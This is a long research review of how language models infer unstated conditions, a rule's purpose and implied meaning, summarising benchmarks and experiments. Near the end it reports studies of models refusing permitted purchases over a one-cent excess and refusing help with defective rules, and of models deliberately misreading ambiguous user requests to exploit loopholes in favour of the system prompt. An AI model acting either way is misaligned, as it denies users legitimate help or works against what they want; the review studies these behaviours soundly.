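The human score is optimistic because it comes from the same ratings used to select the questions. At least four out of five raters had to agree on each version, so human selectivity could not fall below 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, even if it would be lower on unfiltered questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's narrow lead over the raters is therefore weak evidence that it matches people in general. The filter may also exaggerate the gap between the other models and people.

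### Can a better prompt help?

Adding the missing condition to the question helps the models that tend to miss it, but an operator can only add conditions she has thought of. In the couch question, Li and colleagues added that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Clauses like this raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, 11 for Qwen3-32B and at most 7 for the other models, compared with adding an irrelevant remark, such as one about the couch's fabric.

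More general advice did little. Li and colleagues tested four models with one of three requests added to the prompt: to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Of the twelve combinations, only asking DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised selectivity by a statistically reliable amount, 0.04. Six of the twelve estimated effects were negative.

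Listing conditions increased GPT-5.4's unwarranted caution by about five points and barely changed its accuracy when the condition held. Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent place or resource in the question was unavailable raised its over-application by 31 points and lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. Testing only cases where the condition held would have missed this, since accuracy on them hardly changed.

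On HOB, the same request to list conditions seemed to help. The share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, with gains both when the condition held and when it didn't. Llama 4 Scout's share rose too, but its score on questions where the condition held fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The two benchmarks differ in their questions, answer format and grading, and Li and colleagues can't say which difference matters. So the evidence shows only that the benefit for GPT-5.4 disappears in the more controlled test, not that the request is useless for that model.

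Jo's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found much larger effects, but on a single question. The model answered the car-wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no system prompt, or with one that only called it an expert adviser, it never said "drive". When the prompt gave facts about the user, including that her car was in the driveway, it said "drive" 30% of the time. When the prompt instead asked it to describe the situation, task, action and result before giving advice, the rate was 85%. Combining that request with the facts about the user raised the rate to 95%, and adding further background raised it to 100%.

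With the interview method alone, the model had described the task mainly in terms of the car in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Jo concludes that the model already had the information and needed to write down the goal before choosing. The answers fit that conclusion, but no one has tested the method on the gift-card version, so it could simply make the model say "drive" more often. A similar prompt from Li and colleagues, which asks the model to break down the goal, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity.

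Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tested the method in a realistic system prompt, so this study comes closest of these to an operator's situation. The prompt came from an interview-coaching product and had grown to more than 60 lines over months of development. When the method was in a ten-line prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials. When it was in the long prompt, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

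Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before reasoning. In a separate manual test, the model's answer began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the method, got to the fact that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

That is plausible, but Jo didn't remove the answer-first instructions to see whether the score recovered. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, which may have mattered more than the order of the instructions. Still, the owner of the cookware shop probably has a similar line in her prompt, since most shops want short answers that start with the point.

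### When a model sees the problem and carries on

The distance in the car-wash question misleads models, and Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested whether more numbers mislead them further. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests for a plan or calculation that rests on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The right response is to point out the problem instead of producing the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 54.8% of the time, the best of 12 models, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. On average, models did worse as the count of irrelevant numbers in a request rose.

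Models sometimes noticed the problem and still failed. GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem but produced the plan anyway on 44.0% of the requests, and refused to go along on 27.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned it and complied on 13.5%, and refused on 54.8%. When Wu and colleagues asked four models about the same problems outside the original task, the models gave the right response in over 90% of the cases where they had previously noticed the problem and complied. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge that the models have. This result is less surprising than it sounds, since they only re-tested cases in which the models had already shown that they knew, and we can't tell from it whether the models that never mentioned the problem knew about it.

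On SaliTrap too, a short instruction to check whether the task is feasible raised scores substantially. But all of its requests contain a trap, so a model that became suspicious of everything would also score better. The researchers also selected requests that a strong model had failed, so the percentages are a poor guide to performance in ordinary use.

Wu and colleagues say that resistance to these traps correlates with general reasoning ability, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models did outperform their predecessors. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 14.4%, below the older DeepSeek R1 at 23.8%. The newer model was slightly ahead on CORE-100, so which of the two does better depends on the test.

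### Agents that have to look for the condition

In all these studies, the question contains everything a model needs apart from common sense. An agent, a model that takes actions with software, may also have to find out facts before it can tell that a condition applies. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested this with 205 requests to an assistant on a simulated iPhone. They fall into four categories:

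- **Implicit reasoning** (70 requests). A user who asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts.
- **Catastrophic risk** (56). A user who asks the assistant to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose active projects or files without a backup.
- **Privacy and security** (46). A user who asks the assistant to forward an email thread to a new supplier doesn't want to include internal comments about pricing.
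- **Accessibility** (33). A user with poor eyesight who asks for help with a video call may also need larger text.

One user asks the assistant to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each use one to hear a podcast. If the assistant only connects them, each person hears only one stereo channel. It also needs to turn on mono audio and check the left–right balance, which is set heavily to one side. Turning on mono audio pauses the podcast, so the assistant has to restart it. None of this is in the request, but the assistant can discover it by checking the settings. GPT-5 completed the task in eight steps.

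Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the phone using a written description of what each action does, without access to the list of requirements. GPT-5.2 then checks the assistant's actions against that list, and a request counts as a pass only if the assistant met every requirement. The table shows the share of requests that each model passed.

| Developer | Requests passed (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 18.5; GPT-5 44.9; GPT-5.1 20.5; GPT-5.2 33.7; GPT-5.2-pro 48.3 |
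| OpenAI (open models) | GPT-OSS-20B 9.8; GPT-OSS-120B 16.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 28.3; Claude Opus 4.5 39.5 |
| Google | Gemma 3n E4B 4.9; Gemini 3 Flash 30.2; Gemini 3 Pro 38.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 22.4; DeepSeek V3.1 27.3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout 11.2; Llama 4 Maverick 18.0 |

The larger or more expensive model usually did better than its sibling, although some of the differences are within the margin of error. Newer models didn't reliably do better, as GPT-5 beat both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that the skill depends more on what developers emphasise in training than on general capability. Extended thinking added about 1.5 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but nothing for the other models they tried it with.

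The pass rates are low partly by design. The researchers had a model rewrite each request until one of the strong models failed it, and kept only requests that at least one strong model failed and at least one passed. A model also passes a request only if it meets every requirement. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the requirements on average but passed fewer than half of the requests. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

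It's also unclear how much poor inference explains the failures. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts that met some requirements but not others. Agents often acted without checking the calendar or existing settings, turned on a feature without the settings it depended on, or made permanent changes that should have been temporary. An agent that never looks at the balance setting can't infer that it needs changing, even if it understands why two people share a pair of earphones.

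The requests also have no matched versions without the hidden condition. Some requirements forbid actions, which catches a few kinds of excess, but an agent that checked for backups before every deletion would pass the deletion requests without considering which files matter. That agent would be slow for a user who only wanted to empty her spam folder. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, although a short question is sometimes the best response to a vague request.

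One attempted remedy has the agent guess what the user really wants before it looks anything up. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated town, where a question such as "where is Lin Wei?" may really be about whether she is free to talk. The agent estimates the gap between the literal question and the likely need, and it is allowed more lookups when the gap is larger. On 100 such questions, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini, its answers covered 7 percentage points more of the unstated need than those of an agent without this step. The agent also suggested which facts to look up, but it did slightly better with the lookup limit alone.

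## Rules whose text and purpose disagree

A restaurant owner puts up a notice banning dogs, to stop unruly pets from disturbing her customers. A blind man comes in with a well-trained guide dog. He has broken the rule as written, but he has done nothing it is meant to prevent. Unlike the car-wash question, this case has no missing condition. The rule's text and purpose give different answers, as they did for the customer who asked about a lid for a rival's pan.

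Researchers in experimental jurisprudence, which tests how people apply legal concepts, have a standard way to measure how much weight people give to a rule's text and to its purpose. They write four vignettes about the same rule.

| Vignette | Against the text? | Against the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Joe brings his unruly pet dog | Yes | Yes |
| Derek, who is blind, brings his well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
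| Bill brings his naughty pet monkey | No | Yes |
| Steve has a dinner meeting with colleagues and no animal | No | No |

Participants then rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agree that the person "broke the rule". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average ratings are 7 for Joe, 4 for Derek, 3 for Bill and 1 for Steve. The effect of text is the average rating for the two people who went against the text minus the average for the two who didn't:

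(7 + 4)/2 − (3 + 1)/2 = 3.5.

The effect of purpose compares Joe and Bill with Derek and Steve:

(7 + 3)/2 − (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

A reader who only checks for dogs would rate Joe the same as Derek and Bill the same as Steve, so purpose would have no effect on the ratings.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025, revised August 2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave vignettes of this kind to 13 models in five experiments. Besides the restaurant example, they used rules against vehicles in a park, shoes in an apartment and shooting wild animals. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that models use a rule's purpose.

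### Vignettes written after the models' training

Earlier work had found that models and people judge such cases very similarly, but the vignettes and results were on the web, so the models could have memorised them. In Study 1A, Nunes and colleagues wrote a second set of vignettes, in which a squawking parrot replaces the monkey and a man with a disability brings a service dog. They collected the answers by January 2025, and no model in the study had training data from after May 2024.

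The study compared 115 people with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, and ran each model 240 times. Each person or model run rated either the 16 published vignettes or the 16 new ones. Text and purpose both affected every model's ratings on both sets.

The text of a rule affected people's ratings slightly less in the new vignettes (2.78 points) than in the published ones (3.08 points). Nunes and colleagues had predicted that people and models would weigh text and purpose the same way in both sets. The effect of text also fell for the models, from a range of about 3.1–4.2 points across models on the published vignettes to 2.6–3.5 on the new ones, while the effect of purpose rose from 1.7–2.6 to 2.4–3.2.

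Nunes and colleagues argue that models could not have memorised a difference that nobody had planned or published. This is a good argument against memorised answers, but weaker evidence that models judge as people do, because the difference was tiny in people and large in the models. The new vignettes may make the nuisance more obvious (a squawking parrot is plainly a disturbance, while a naughty monkey might be a quiet thief), and the models may have reacted to this more strongly than people did.

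The models' answers also varied less than people's. Nunes and colleagues had tried to prevent this by adjusting each model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to match the human spread on the published vignettes as closely as possible. But the typical standard deviation for a single vignette was 1.16 points among people and about 0.6 for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Even if a third of people think the guide dog breaks the rule, a model asked a hundred times may give nearly the same answer every time.

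### Different system prompts and a reversed scale

Study 1B repeated the experiment with newer and cheaper models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Nunes and colleagues used four system prompts, ranging from a single sentence to a longer version with instructions on how to format the answer. They also reversed the scale in half of the runs, so that 1 meant "strongly agree". On the reversed scale, a model that had only learned to answer 6 or 7 whenever a story contained a forbidden dog would express the opposite judgment.

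The effects of text and purpose varied with the prompt and the scale, but both remained significant and in the expected direction for every model under every variation. The text effect was larger, ranging from 1.75 to 2.72, while the purpose effect ranged from 0.8 to 1.19.

Nunes and colleagues also correlated each model's average rating for each vignette with the human average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in step with people's. The median across all the variations was about 0.91, and the lowest was 0.775, for GPT-5 mini. These figures sound more impressive than they are, because a model can get a high correlation without using purpose at all. In the invented example, a reader who only checks for dogs would still have a correlation of

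3.5 / √(3.5² + 2.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.81

with the human ratings, where 0.5 is a small adjustment for the way text and purpose combine. Half of the vignettes are easy, since text and purpose agree, and every sensible reader gets those right. The separate effect of purpose is therefore better evidence than the correlation.

By the time of Study 1B, the second set of vignettes was also online, so the newer models could have been trained on it. But the correlations were higher on that set than on the older one, the opposite of what we would expect from memorisation, since the older set had been public for longer.

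### Telling a model to hurry

In a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, participants who had to wait 15 seconds before answering gave more weight to a rule's text and less to its purpose than those who had to answer within four seconds. Going against the text raised the share who said the rule was broken by about 48 percentage points under time pressure and 66 after the delay, while the effect of going against the purpose fell from 39 points to 24.

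In Study 2A, Nunes and colleagues told the models from Study 1A either that "you will only have 4 seconds to answer" or that they must reflect for 15 seconds. The models answered with a single number in both cases, so the instruction did not change how much computation they did. A model applying the rule itself would therefore have no reason to change its answers, but one reproducing the published results should change them as people did.

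The instruction to hurry or wait affected Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. When a person had gone against only the text of a rule, as with the guide dog, Gemini classified the act as a violation 54% of the time when told to hurry and 70% when told to wait, and Claude did so 89% and 98% of the time. This matches the human pattern. When a person had gone against only the purpose, Gemini's rate hardly changed. Claude's rose slightly, from 18% when told to hurry to 24% when told to wait, whereas people become less likely to find a violation when told to wait.

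All four newer models in Study 2B responded differently when given the instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted as people do, while GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B gave purpose more weight after the supposed delay. These shifts often disappeared when the system prompt or the scale changed, but the effects of text and purpose persisted.

Nunes and colleagues take the mixed results as evidence against memorisation, but under their interpretation very few results could support it. If a model ignores the time limit, they count that as mastery, and if it reacts in the wrong direction, they count that against memorisation too. Only a model that copies people exactly would support memorisation, and two of the eight models came close. A model may also reasonably treat "you will only have 4 seconds" as a request to play a hurried person, since the system prompt told it that it was a study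 participant.

They also suggest that copying the human pattern was most common in models with fewer parameters, and that larger models may generalise better. The evidence for this is thin because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of these models, and Qwen3-235B has more parameters than Llama 3.2 90B but uses only 22 billion of them at a time. Nunes and colleagues call for comparisons within model families.

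### More reasoning effort

Reasoning models allow a fairer test of deliberation because their effort setting changes how much they can write before they answer. Study 3 used GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS-120B, with 60 runs each at low, medium and high effort. Nunes and colleagues removed the instructions about time and asked whether the person had broken the rule.

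For GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning effort made no detectable difference. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of text fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.76 at medium and 0.69 at high, so the model became a little less literal. GPT-OSS-120B found fewer violations at medium and high effort than at low, though the size of the change depended on the kind of vignette. Nunes and colleagues describe both changes as trends towards purpose. Text and purpose affected every model's answers at every effort level.

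They conclude that models apply rules fluently, as a competent speaker uses a word without working out its definition. However, with 60 runs per setting, they could easily have missed a modest effect. A higher effort setting also doesn't guarantee more reasoning. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 produced reasoning for only three of its 24 answers at high effort, so for that model the comparison may often have been between two immediate answers.

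The written reasoning that Nunes and colleagues examined, mostly from GPT-OSS-120B, is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. It tended to rely on the rule's text, even when the person had violated only its purpose, and it rarely mentioned the purpose. Yet the final answers did depend on purpose. The written reasoning may leave out some of what determines the answer, but the sample was too small to tell.

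### From sensitivity to mastery

The experiments make it very unlikely that models only repeat memorised answers to these particular stories. Nunes and colleagues go further and infer "conceptual mastery", a general competence in applying rules. There are three reasons to doubt this inference.

The new vignettes closely resemble the published ones, with the same four rules, purposes and kinds of exception but different names and animals. The rules themselves are also familiar. *Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview of research on how models handle language about language, introduces legal interpretation with the ban on vehicles in a park and the question of whether it covers wheelchairs and ambulances. A model that has read many such discussions, and many signs that say "no dogs except guide dogs", may have learned that harmless exceptions count as weaker violations. That pattern would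 carry over to a new service dog without memorisation, but it might fail for a rule as odd as a ban on mentioning copper pans before noon.

The vignettes also state the purpose right after the rule, so the models only had to weigh it. An assistant usually has to work out the purpose itself, because operators seldom write down their reasons. The results therefore show that models can use a purpose they are given, but the vignettes don't test how often models would find it on their own.

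Finally, whether somebody "broke the rule" is a different question from what the rule's author would want. A person can think Derek technically broke the rule and still be sure the owner would welcome him. A high rating for Derek therefore doesn't mean a model missed the rule's purpose, nor does agreeing with people about the word "broke" prove that the model understood it.

The experiments also can't show which part of training produced the ability, since all 13 models Nunes and colleagues tested had been through post-training.

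### When the wording of the question changes the answer

Purpose matters less when the legal question is only what a phrase means to ordinary readers. American judges often interpret contracts and statutes this way, and some have consulted chatbots about it. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes. In one, a policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and an accident damages a GPS unit inside the car. The researchers asked the models whether the policy covered the loss, and already had about 30 human answers for each dispute.

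They asked every question in nine ways. Some versions asked whether the customer was covered, others whether he was not covered, and others whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Some offered options A and B in either order. A reader who had reached a view on the policy would express the same view every time, but the models did so in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

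Some models' answers hardly depended on the dispute. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes under the plain yes-or-no wording. In 129 disputes, the smallest instruction-tuned Llama model's answers split five to four across the nine wordings. A model that always answers "yes" or "A" would produce exactly that split, because those answers mean "covered" in five of the wordings and "not covered" in the other four.

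Complete agreement across nine wordings is a strict standard, though, and one wording ("do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered") would confuse many people. GPT-4 gave consistent answers to all nine in only five of the 138 disputes, but to at least seven of the nine in 125.

Size and instruction tuning both helped the models predict people's answers. For each model, the table gives the R² for the wording that worked best. R² is the share of the variation in human answers that the model's probabilities account for.

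| Llama 3 size | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3B | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 8B | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 70B | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Instruction tuning did not change the smallest model's agreement with people's answers and roughly doubled the largest model's, although the tuned 70B model comes from a later release than its base model. GPT-4 reached 0.60. These are each model's best results from nine wordings, and under one of the other wordings the tuned 70B model's answers were negatively related to people's.

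GPT-4 also made errors that were hard to excuse. In one case, an insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. A sculptor filled her bath with paint, the bath cracked, and the paint ruined her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the damage, but only 17% of people did.

These results seem to contradict Nunes and colleagues, who found that changes to the prompt mattered little. Part of the reason is that the insurance disputes depend on borderline cases of a word's meaning, where people often disagree, while the restaurant vignettes mostly depend on obvious facts. Purushothama and colleagues also chose mainly base models and lightly trained ones, to test a judge's claim that a huge amount of training text is enough to teach a model ordinary meaning.

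Newer models show clearer gains in consistency than in judgement. Purushothama and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, in which GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly consistent answers across wordings but still matched people's judgements poorly. The review in *Speaking of Language* similarly describes the newest commercial models as less sensitive to framing than small ones but still capable of implausible answers.

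Models did better in other comparisons. *Traditional and Computational Canons*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, found that leading models predicted how ordinary readers would understand a legal text about as well as judges did in real cases, even after allowing for models that might already know the case. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models and people on 25 hard questions about what is reasonable in law. Their answers tended to align, but differed significantly on 19 of the questions, mostly by moderate amounts. The models' answers were also more uniform and leaned towards governments and companies. On one question, about the detention of immigrants, a model's rating was higher than a person's in 94% of pairings, so overall agreement can hide a consistent bias on important questions.

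### When nobody states the purpose

Two 2026 studies come closer to testing purpose inference, because the models had to work out what a document's writers wanted. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested models on contracts with a missing term. In one comparison, showing the models the rest of the contract raised their accuracy at reconstructing the term by 7.3 percentage points, to 61%. In another, accuracy with the rest of the contract reached 82%.

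In the more revealing test, the researchers told the models that a user had forgotten to attach the contract, gave only its title, and asked for their best guess. The models could still answer by template matching, using what such contracts usually say. This failed for an artist's contract that had unusual terms for its type, and accuracy fell almost to chance. The right answer depended on that contract's particular text, so the models that read it must have used it.

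Familiar clauses can also mislead models. In one dispute about what a company could recover, the paper suggests that the models relied too heavily on the clause that set product prices. A missing term is also easier to handle than a rule that is wrong as written, because the model doesn't have to contradict the text.

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with agents that work under a company's written policy, using a standard benchmark altered so that the policy's wording differed from what the company actually required. Agents that used existing methods to keep notes on earlier tasks almost never succeeded in these cases. They assumed the written policy was correct, so their notes reinforced behaviour that followed the text but was wrong. A new method that revised the agent's reading of the policy after corrections closed as much as 82% of the gap to a human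 who knew the true requirements.

Operators face this situation when their instructions did not foresee a case, and the result is discouraging. But a careful human employee might not have done much better without the corrections. If neither the policy nor the request contains any hint of the true requirement, nobody can infer it, and the sensible response is to ask.

### Judging a violation and acting on the rule

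An assistant usually has to decide whether to sell the flour, process the refund or answer the question, rather than say whether somebody broke a rule. Models are stricter when making these decisions than Nunes and colleagues' results suggest.

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) gave models and people decisions with a stated limit. In one, a friend wants flour and has named a maximum price, but the shop charges one cent more. People were much more willing than the models to buy it, and became more willing as the excess shrank. The models, which included Claude Opus 4, refused almost every time, whatever the size of the excess, and often reasoned that even a small breach was unacceptable. The friend presumably wanted flour and didn't want to overpay, and refusing over one cent serves neither wish. A strict reading is safer when the assistant can't tell why the limit exists, but that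 doesn't explain why the size of the excess made so little difference.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied rules that arguably don't deserve compliance. They generated 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Most involved a rule with a serious defect, such as being obsolete, applied retroactively or made by someone without the authority to make it, while a control group involved sound rules. Eighteen configurations of recent models, from families including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, refused 75.4% of the requests about defective rules. In 57.5% of cases the models engaged with the reason against the rule, but they generally still declined to help.

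Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusal is decoupled from the models' ability to reason about rules. The models may recognize a rule's purpose but have learned a habit of refusing, though other explanations are possible. A model has only the user's account, and someone who wants to break a fair rule will also describe it as unfair. Helping a person evade a rule is also a bigger step than agreeing that the rule is bad. Their cases concern unjust rules more often than rules whose purpose doesn't apply, so the 75.4% is a poor estimate of how often an assistant would turn away the guide dog.

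A model can also recognise a purpose and work against it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reports that when a user's ambiguous request conflicted with the system prompt, models selectively misread the request in a way that suited the system prompt. To do this deliberately, a model has to infer what the user wants well enough to avoid providing it.

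## Understanding implied meaning, from base model to preference optimisation

The guide-dog experiments tested only finished models. Researchers have studied a related skill, understanding what people mean but don't say, by comparing the same model before and after each stage of training.

Suppose a woman leaving work on a Friday asks a colleague, "Are you going to the gym?" and he replies, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" His reply is literally another question, but she understands it as yes because she assumes that he is trying to answer her, that the obvious reply to his question is "no, never", and that it is Friday. Linguists call a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it an implicature. He could also have said, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up", which gives the same answer as a small confession rather than a joke.

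Understanding implicature and inferring the purpose of an instruction are similar skills, because both involve working out something unstated, but understanding implicature may be easier. The man at work chooses his words so that his colleague can infer what he means. The cookware shop's owner left out her reason for banning talk of competitors' products without considering whether anyone could work it out.

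### Which kinds of fine-tuning helped early models

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 indirect replies to yes-or-no questions. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies "I have to work". The researchers wrote out each exchange twice, once ending with "which means no" and once with "which means yes", and checked which version the model assigned the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. The table shows results for some of the models, as percentages.

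| Training | Model | No worked examples in the prompt | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | GPT-3 175B | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| Pre-training only | Cohere 52B | 58.5 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | BlenderBot 2.7B | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| Fine-tuned with one instruction per dataset | Flan-T5 11B | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Fine-tuned with a new instruction for each example | Cohere-command 52B | 60.2 | 75.4 |
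| Fine-tuned with a new instruction for each example | OpenAI text-davinci-001 | 72.3 | 74.5 |
| Fine-tuned with a new instruction for each example | GPT-4 | 81.8 | 82.0 |

Only the models trained with a different instruction for each example did well. Models fine-tuned on conversations barely beat guessing, although indirect replies are common in conversation. OpenAI did not publish how it trained its models, so the fairest comparison is between Cohere's base model and the command model Cohere fine-tuned from it. These two scored within two points of each other without worked examples but ten points apart with five.

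A single worked example raised the command model's score from 60.2% to 72.8%. Ruis and colleagues doubted that one example could teach a model what indirect replies mean, so they repeated the test on two models with random answers in the examples, and scores did not fall. The examples had mainly prompted the models to answer yes or no, so a score near chance may mean only that a model isn't giving the expected kind of answer.

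Size helped the fine-tuned models most. Without worked examples, four OpenAI models of increasing size scored 56.5%, 64.5%, 69.0% and 72.3%, and no other family improved reliably with size. With worked examples, some base models also improved with size, but slowly. Ruis and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 would need 642 billion parameters to match people, while Cohere's fine-tuned model would need 125 billion. These estimates are very rough because they extend a straight line from each family's two largest models.

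Ruis and colleagues also sorted some of the exchanges by how much context the reader needs. "Some", in reply to "You know all these people?", implies "not all" in almost any context. "I've gotta get up early" means "no" only if the question was something like whether to stay for another drink. GPT-4's advantage over Cohere's command model came mostly from replies that need little context, and the two did about equally well on replies that need more. The researchers labelled only 47 exchanges of the first kind and 94 of the second, but the result is consistent with GPT-4 having learned more patterns, since a model can learn the usual meaning of "some" as a pattern.

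### The same models after each stage

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, avoided the problem of secret training methods by using open models, some of which have published versions from after pre-training, SFT and DPO. They tested 22 models and asked for explanations rather than yes-or-no answers. Each item contains a remark and two possible replies, such as the two about the gym, and the model must explain what the speaker intends by the first reply and why someone might prefer it to the second.

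GPT-4o drafted the conversations and the reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked all 1,298 drafts and kept the 650 they all approved. Swapping the two replies in each gave 1,300 items. GPT-4.1 scored each explanation from 1 to 10 against the reference.

Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had average scores of about 6, and models after DPO generally scored 8 or more. In one item, a guest arrives two hours late to a dinner party, and the host sarcastically says he is glad she could fit them into her schedule. She jokes about being fashionably late. The OLMo-2-7B base model identified the light tone but described her reply as an expression of gratitude, and it scored 5.

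GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from two stages of the same model and picked the better one. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it preferred the later stage's explanation.

| Comparison | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT against base | 73.1 | 43.2 | 73.7 | 61.3 |
| DPO against SFT | 80.2 | 92.3 | 68.0 | 90.4 |
| DPO against base | 89.2 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 89.0 |

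Yu and colleagues describe an improvement at each stage across all sizes, but OLMo-2-32B's base model beat its SFT version 56.7% of the time. SFT also helped the larger Tülu model less than the smaller one. Perhaps a large base model already explains replies well, and SFT pulls it towards the average of its training examples. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) reports something similar for models directing another model through a building task. SFT often made them slightly worse, and DPO brought them back up. That task tests how well a model expresses itself rather than how well it understands others, so the parallel is loose.

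To separate the effects of size and data, Yu and colleagues compared base models pre-trained on the same text. The 70B Llama 3.1 model beat the small one in 66% of comparisons, and larger Qwen3 models beat smaller ones. More text seemed to help too. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 6.48, while OLMo-2-7B averaged 6.13 despite having four times as many parameters. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) and OLMo-2-7B on 4 trillion. The comparison between Qwen3 and OLMo is weaker evidence because their developers also chose different text and may have filtered it differently.

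### Why the two studies disagree about base models

Ruis and colleagues concluded that pre-training alone had not produced an understanding of implied meaning, while Yu and colleagues found that base models already had some. Part of the disagreement comes from the answer format. A ten-point scale can give credit for a half-right interpretation, unlike a yes-or-no test. But the scale has no baseline for guessing like the 50% on a yes-or-no test, and an explanation that got the guest's intention wrong still received half marks, so it is hard to say how much understanding a 6 represents.

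The answer format can't explain everything, though. When Yu and colleagues gave newer base models the yes-or-no test without worked examples, Qwen3-0.6B scored 63.8%, Qwen3-4B 69.5% and OLMo-2-32B 75.5%. GPT-3 had scored 57.7%, despite having almost 300 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B. Yu and colleagues attribute the newer models' higher scores to better pre-training.

Two other changes since 2022 may have contributed. The exchanges come from a dataset published in 2020, so newer models may have trained on them and their answers. Developers also increasingly include instructions and responses in pre-training text, as Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A recent base model may therefore have already had some of the training that GPT-3 got only when OpenAI fine-tuned it.

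### Better understanding or better explanations

The gains after SFT and DPO could partly reflect style, because post-training teaches a model to write fluent, well-organised answers, and an AI grader may prefer those even when they are no more accurate. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to ignore formatting, and two trained annotators checked 150 of its scores and 150 of its comparisons. On the comparisons, agreement beyond chance (where 0 is none and 1 is complete) was 0.56 for base against SFT, 0.73 for SFT against DPO and 0.67 for base against DPO. Agreement was fairly good overall but weakest for base against SFT, where the exception occurred. People may also share any bias the grader has towards fluent writing.

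GPT-4o drafted the reference explanations, which adds to the problem because a model scores highly by interpreting a reply as GPT-4o did. Preference data often comes from similar models, so DPO may partly teach a model to write the kind of explanation that the references contain. Human filtering removed bad drafts but couldn't add conversations that GPT-4o would have misread.

Another choice favours the base models. GPT-4.1 could mark an answer as invalid if it was nonsense, and Yu and colleagues left those answers out of the averages. Suppose that a fifth of a base model's answers were nonsense and the rest averaged 6. Scoring the nonsense as 1 would lower the average to

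0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.

Some of the improvement is clearly in content. In one item, a painter asks his brother to move a ladder, and one possible reply is "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The OLMo-2-7B base model wrongly described this as not necessarily an offer to move it. The SFT version avoided the mistake by not discussing that reply, and the DPO version correctly described it as an acknowledgement followed by an offer.

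A test that requires no explanation would remove most of the advantage a model gets from writing well. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on successive versions of several models, including two that Yu and colleagues had tested. They used Ruis and colleagues' indirect replies, with four worked examples in every prompt, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. They also tested sentences such as "Some boys play", asking whether the speaker believes that not all the boys play. The table gives both results as percentages.

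| Model | Stage | Indirect replies understood | "Some" taken to mean "not all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Base | 69.8 | 43.6 |
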